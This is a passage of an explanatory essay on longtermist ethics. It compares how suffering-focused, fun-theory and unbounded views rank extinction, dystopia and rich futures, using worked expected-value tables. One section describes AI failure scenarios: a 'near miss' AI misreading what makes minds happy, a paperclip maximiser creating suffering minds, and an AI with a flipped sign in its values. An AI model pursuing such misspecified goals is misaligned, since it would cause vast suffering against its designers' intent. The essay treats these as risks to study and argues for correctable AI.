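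Their main argument is about what future people will want. Those people may share our considered values or care about unrelated things, but they are unlikely to hold the exact opposite of our values, because so many other values are possible. More people will therefore deliberately create happy minds than miserable ones. Minds designed for happiness should also produce far more welfare per unit of resources than minds that suffer as a side effect of their work, so a small share of resources spent on happy minds could outweigh the suffering caused by a much larger share used without concern for welfare.

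Critics reply that neglect can do enormous harm even if nobody has opposite values. Nobody built factory farms to hurt animals, for example. And if happiness can't make up for suffering, the happy minds don't cancel the harm. Brauner and Grosse-Holz agree that expansion into space, taken by itself, looks bad on relatively strong suffering-focused views, but they think other considerations make survival look better.

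One is that someone else might settle the same part of space. Suppose human expansion would cause 1 unit of suffering. If humanity dies out, another civilisation will take its place with probability *p* and cause *x* units. Ignoring all other effects, human survival reduces expected suffering only if

*p* × *x* > 1

If *p* is 0.2, the other civilisation would have to cause more than five times as much suffering as ours. We have no good evidence for either number. Another civilisation might also arrive much later and reach less of the universe, which would reduce *x*.

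Future people might also relieve suffering that already exists, on Earth or elsewhere. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that this benefit could exceed the harm of expansion. They assume that future people will spend 40 times as many resources on goals we would endorse as on opposite ones. If the ratio were ten to one, the harm would exceed the benefit.

Less speculatively, work against extinction usually has other effects. Preventing pandemics and nuclear war also prevents catastrophes that would kill hundreds of millions of people and leave the survivors with worse values and more conflict. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that this adds about half as much long-term benefit as avoiding extinction. Gloor thinks 80–93% of large biological or nuclear catastrophes would only delay expansion into space. But preventing them would still make expansion more likely, and Gloor tentatively judges that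 on strongly suffering-focused views, the harm from this outweighs the benefits of a more stable world.

Some people think humanity should survive mainly so that wiser descendants can decide whether to expand. Gloor finds this unconvincing as a reason for people worried about suffering, as do Brauner and Grosse-Holz. Descendants wise enough to hold back would probably have expanded humanely anyway, while cruel or indifferent ones wouldn't hold back.

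Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that reducing extinction risk is positive on many views and extremely valuable on some. On the most sceptical view they consider, which focuses strongly on suffering, targeted work against extinction is roughly neutral, though this is very uncertain. Gloor calls such work unpromising and possibly negative. Work to prevent extinction caused by AI is an exception, because a misaligned AI might spread through space and create suffering minds.

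The table gives the priorities that seem to follow from each view on these estimates. Different estimates could change the order.

| View | First priority | The other aims |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism that adds up pleasure | Improvement, by getting more pleasure from the same resources | Survival is next if the future is likely to be good; vast suffering matters more if it is likely |
| Fun theory, if value is fragile | Survival with human values in control | Improvement is next, including preventing vast suffering |
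| Easygoing view with a limit on bads | Survival | Improvement adds little unless terrible futures are likely |
| Strong extra weight for suffering, or a lexical threshold | Preventing vast suffering | Improvement is next; the value of survival is unclear |
| Strict minimalism | Preventing vast suffering | Improvement and survival matter only if they reduce suffering |

### A safe option and a risky one

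Forethought illustrates the conflict with a choice between two options. The safe one gives a 5% chance of eutopia, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia (the happy solar system) and a 5% chance of extinction. The risky one gives a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. For simplicity, let eutopia be the best feasible future, worth 1, and dystopia the worst.

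On an unbounded view, where value keeps growing with scale, common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 and dystopia −1. The options therefore score:

Safe: 0.05 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0 ≈ 0.05

Risky: 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.6

Common-sense utopia is worth 0.8 on both bounded views. Dystopia is worth −1 if both goods and bads have a limit, and −10,000 in Forethought's example if only goods do.

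| View | Safe option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Bounded above and below | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| Bounded only above | 0.77 | −999.3 |

On the unbounded view, the risky option would win even with a 30% chance of dystopia in place of extinction, since it would still score 0.4. On both bounded views, the safe option would win even if dystopia were impossible, because the risky option could then score only 0.7. When bads have no limit, the possibility of dystopia turns a modest preference for safety into an overwhelming one.

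A strict minimalist can't use these scores but can compare the suffering directly. Common-sense utopia contains almost none. If the worst feasible future fills 10²² star systems with misery, a 10% chance of it means an expected 10²¹ such systems. The minimalist therefore chooses the safe option, as does someone who thinks a happy solar system is nearly as good as things can get. But the minimalist would like that option even better if its 90% chance of common-sense utopia were a 90% chance of a completely painless world, populated or empty.

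Someone equally confident in the three views in the table could average the scores as they stand, which gives 0.53 for the safe option and about −333 for the risky one. But the answer again depends on how they compare the views.

We could instead assume that the worst future is equally bad on the unbounded view and the view bounded only above. We then multiply every value on the unbounded view by 10,000, which makes the best feasible future worth 10,000 on that view. The averages become about 167 for the safe option and 1,667 for the risky one. A third method, which equalises how much values vary on each view, puts the safe option only slightly ahead.

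### How a good future could go wrong

People trying to create something wonderful could cause a dystopia through a near miss, in which they get most things right but make a mistake that causes terrible harm. Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik's website, gives the example of people asking an AI to fill the reachable universe with happy creatures. The AI slightly misunderstands what makes a mind happy and instead creates creatures with severe depression or anxiety.

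An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would have no reason to create so many minds, but it might still create some that suffered, for example by running simulations or building conscious tools. Suppose it used a millionth of its resources on suffering minds, while a failed attempt at a rich future used 1%. If each unit of resources produced the same amount of suffering, the failed attempt would cause 10,000 times as much.

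Tomasik's more extreme example is an AI with a perfect description of human values and one wrong sign, so that it minimises what it should maximise. With the sign wrong, a more accurate description produces a worse result. This is a toy case, and engineers could guard against it with independent checks, but people do make such mistakes. In 2016, an aide on Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign meant to call a fraudulent email "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate". The typo did more damage than a nonsensical reply would have, because it helped hackers get into the campaign chairman's account.

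A sign error is especially dangerous when an AI's goal is to reduce something already rare. If the universe would otherwise contain a millionth of the suffering it could hold, a correctly programmed AI could remove at most that millionth, while an AI with the wrong sign could create nearly all the rest. The goal would then do more harm than good if the chance of a sign error exceeded about one in a million. Tomasik treats this as a simplified calculation and doesn't conclude that concern for suffering is harmful overall.

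The risk might first rise and then fall as people get better at giving AI human values. Without any such effort, an AI's values would be too far from human ones for a near miss, and complete success would rule one out. We don't know where the risk peaks or whether we have passed that point.

The evidence that near misses would usually be worse than other failures is weak, consisting of thought experiments and a few everyday analogies. Tomasik notes that an AI with nearly human values might avoid causing the worst agony, while a paperclip maker would have no reason to. Gloor expects most failed attempts to cause about as much suffering as an AI with unrelated goals, but worries that a small number could be exceptionally bad. That possibility supports precautions, such as building AI that people can still correct and not trying to give early systems a complete account of human values, but it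 doesn't show that people should give up on a rich future.

Controlling AI successfully might not be enough either. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* warns that aligning powerful AI with society's present values could make the flaws in those values permanent. A society that ignored suffering in strange digital minds could then cause a catastrophe even if its AI did exactly what it wanted.

### What the views can agree on

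A fun theorist would rank a rich future without suffering as the best of the five imagined futures, and a strict minimalist would rank none above it. This is why Ajantaival (2022) thinks minimalists can share the goal of a world without suffering.

We can see how much the two sides have in common by moving one percentage point of probability from one outcome to another. Suppose a fun theorist values a rich future without suffering at 1, extinction at 0 and dystopia at −1. Ignoring wild animals, a minimalist values the first two at 0 and dystopia at −1. (The units in the two columns needn't be equal.)

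| Change | Gain for the fun theorist | Gain for the minimalist |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction becomes rich without suffering | 0.01 | 0 |
| Dystopia becomes extinction | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Dystopia becomes rich without suffering | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The fun theorist gains most from turning a dystopia into a rich future, and the minimalist has no better option. So Gloor recommends preventing suffering in ways that preserve whatever else is good about the future. If a disease would torment 1% of a flourishing population, nearly everyone would welcome a cure, but very few would welcome preventing the whole civilisation from existing.

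*Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* points out that people don't need a suffering-focused view to want to prevent vast suffering. Some may see preventing it as a duty to victims, or as what a compassionate person would do. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* notes that preventing extinction also matters even if there is no value in creating new people, because extinction would mean billions of premature deaths.

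People who disagree about the best future could also agree on a good position from which to choose one. MacAskill calls this viatopia, a society that can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. It would probably have a low risk of catastrophe, make room for many moral views and make major decisions carefully. Someone with a suffering-focused view would also want firm protections against cruelty, since beings could suffer while society was still deliberating.

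### What still divides them

The two views are harder to reconcile when a rich future involves risk. Suppose a project would replace certain extinction with a 99% chance of a rich future without suffering and a 1% chance of dystopia. With the values above, the project is worth 0.98 to the fun theorist and −0.01 to the minimalist. Lowering the risk of dystopia would weaken the minimalist's objection, but only eliminating that risk would remove the objection, unless survival would also prevent suffering elsewhere.

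The two views also disagree about creating new populations when nobody needs rescuing. If the inhabitants of a planet that is already a stable paradise could fill the galaxies with others like it, a fun theorist who thinks value grows with the number of flourishing lives would see an enormous reason to do so. One who thinks value levels off would see much less reason. For a minimalist, the new lives could at best be as free of suffering as empty space, so even a small risk of misery is a reason not to expand.

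Delaying expansion into space could narrow the disagreement. Gloor argues that delays matter very little compared with the quality of what eventually spreads through space, unless they last for something like millions of years. Suppose that waiting a thousand years would lose a millionth of the reachable resources but cut the risk of dystopia from 1% to 0.1%. A fun theorist should gladly wait, and a minimalist would much prefer waiting to expanding immediately. After the thousand years, however, the fun theorist would see value in filling the empty galaxies with happy lives, while the minimalist would see no gain from those lives and a remaining 0.1% risk of dystopia.
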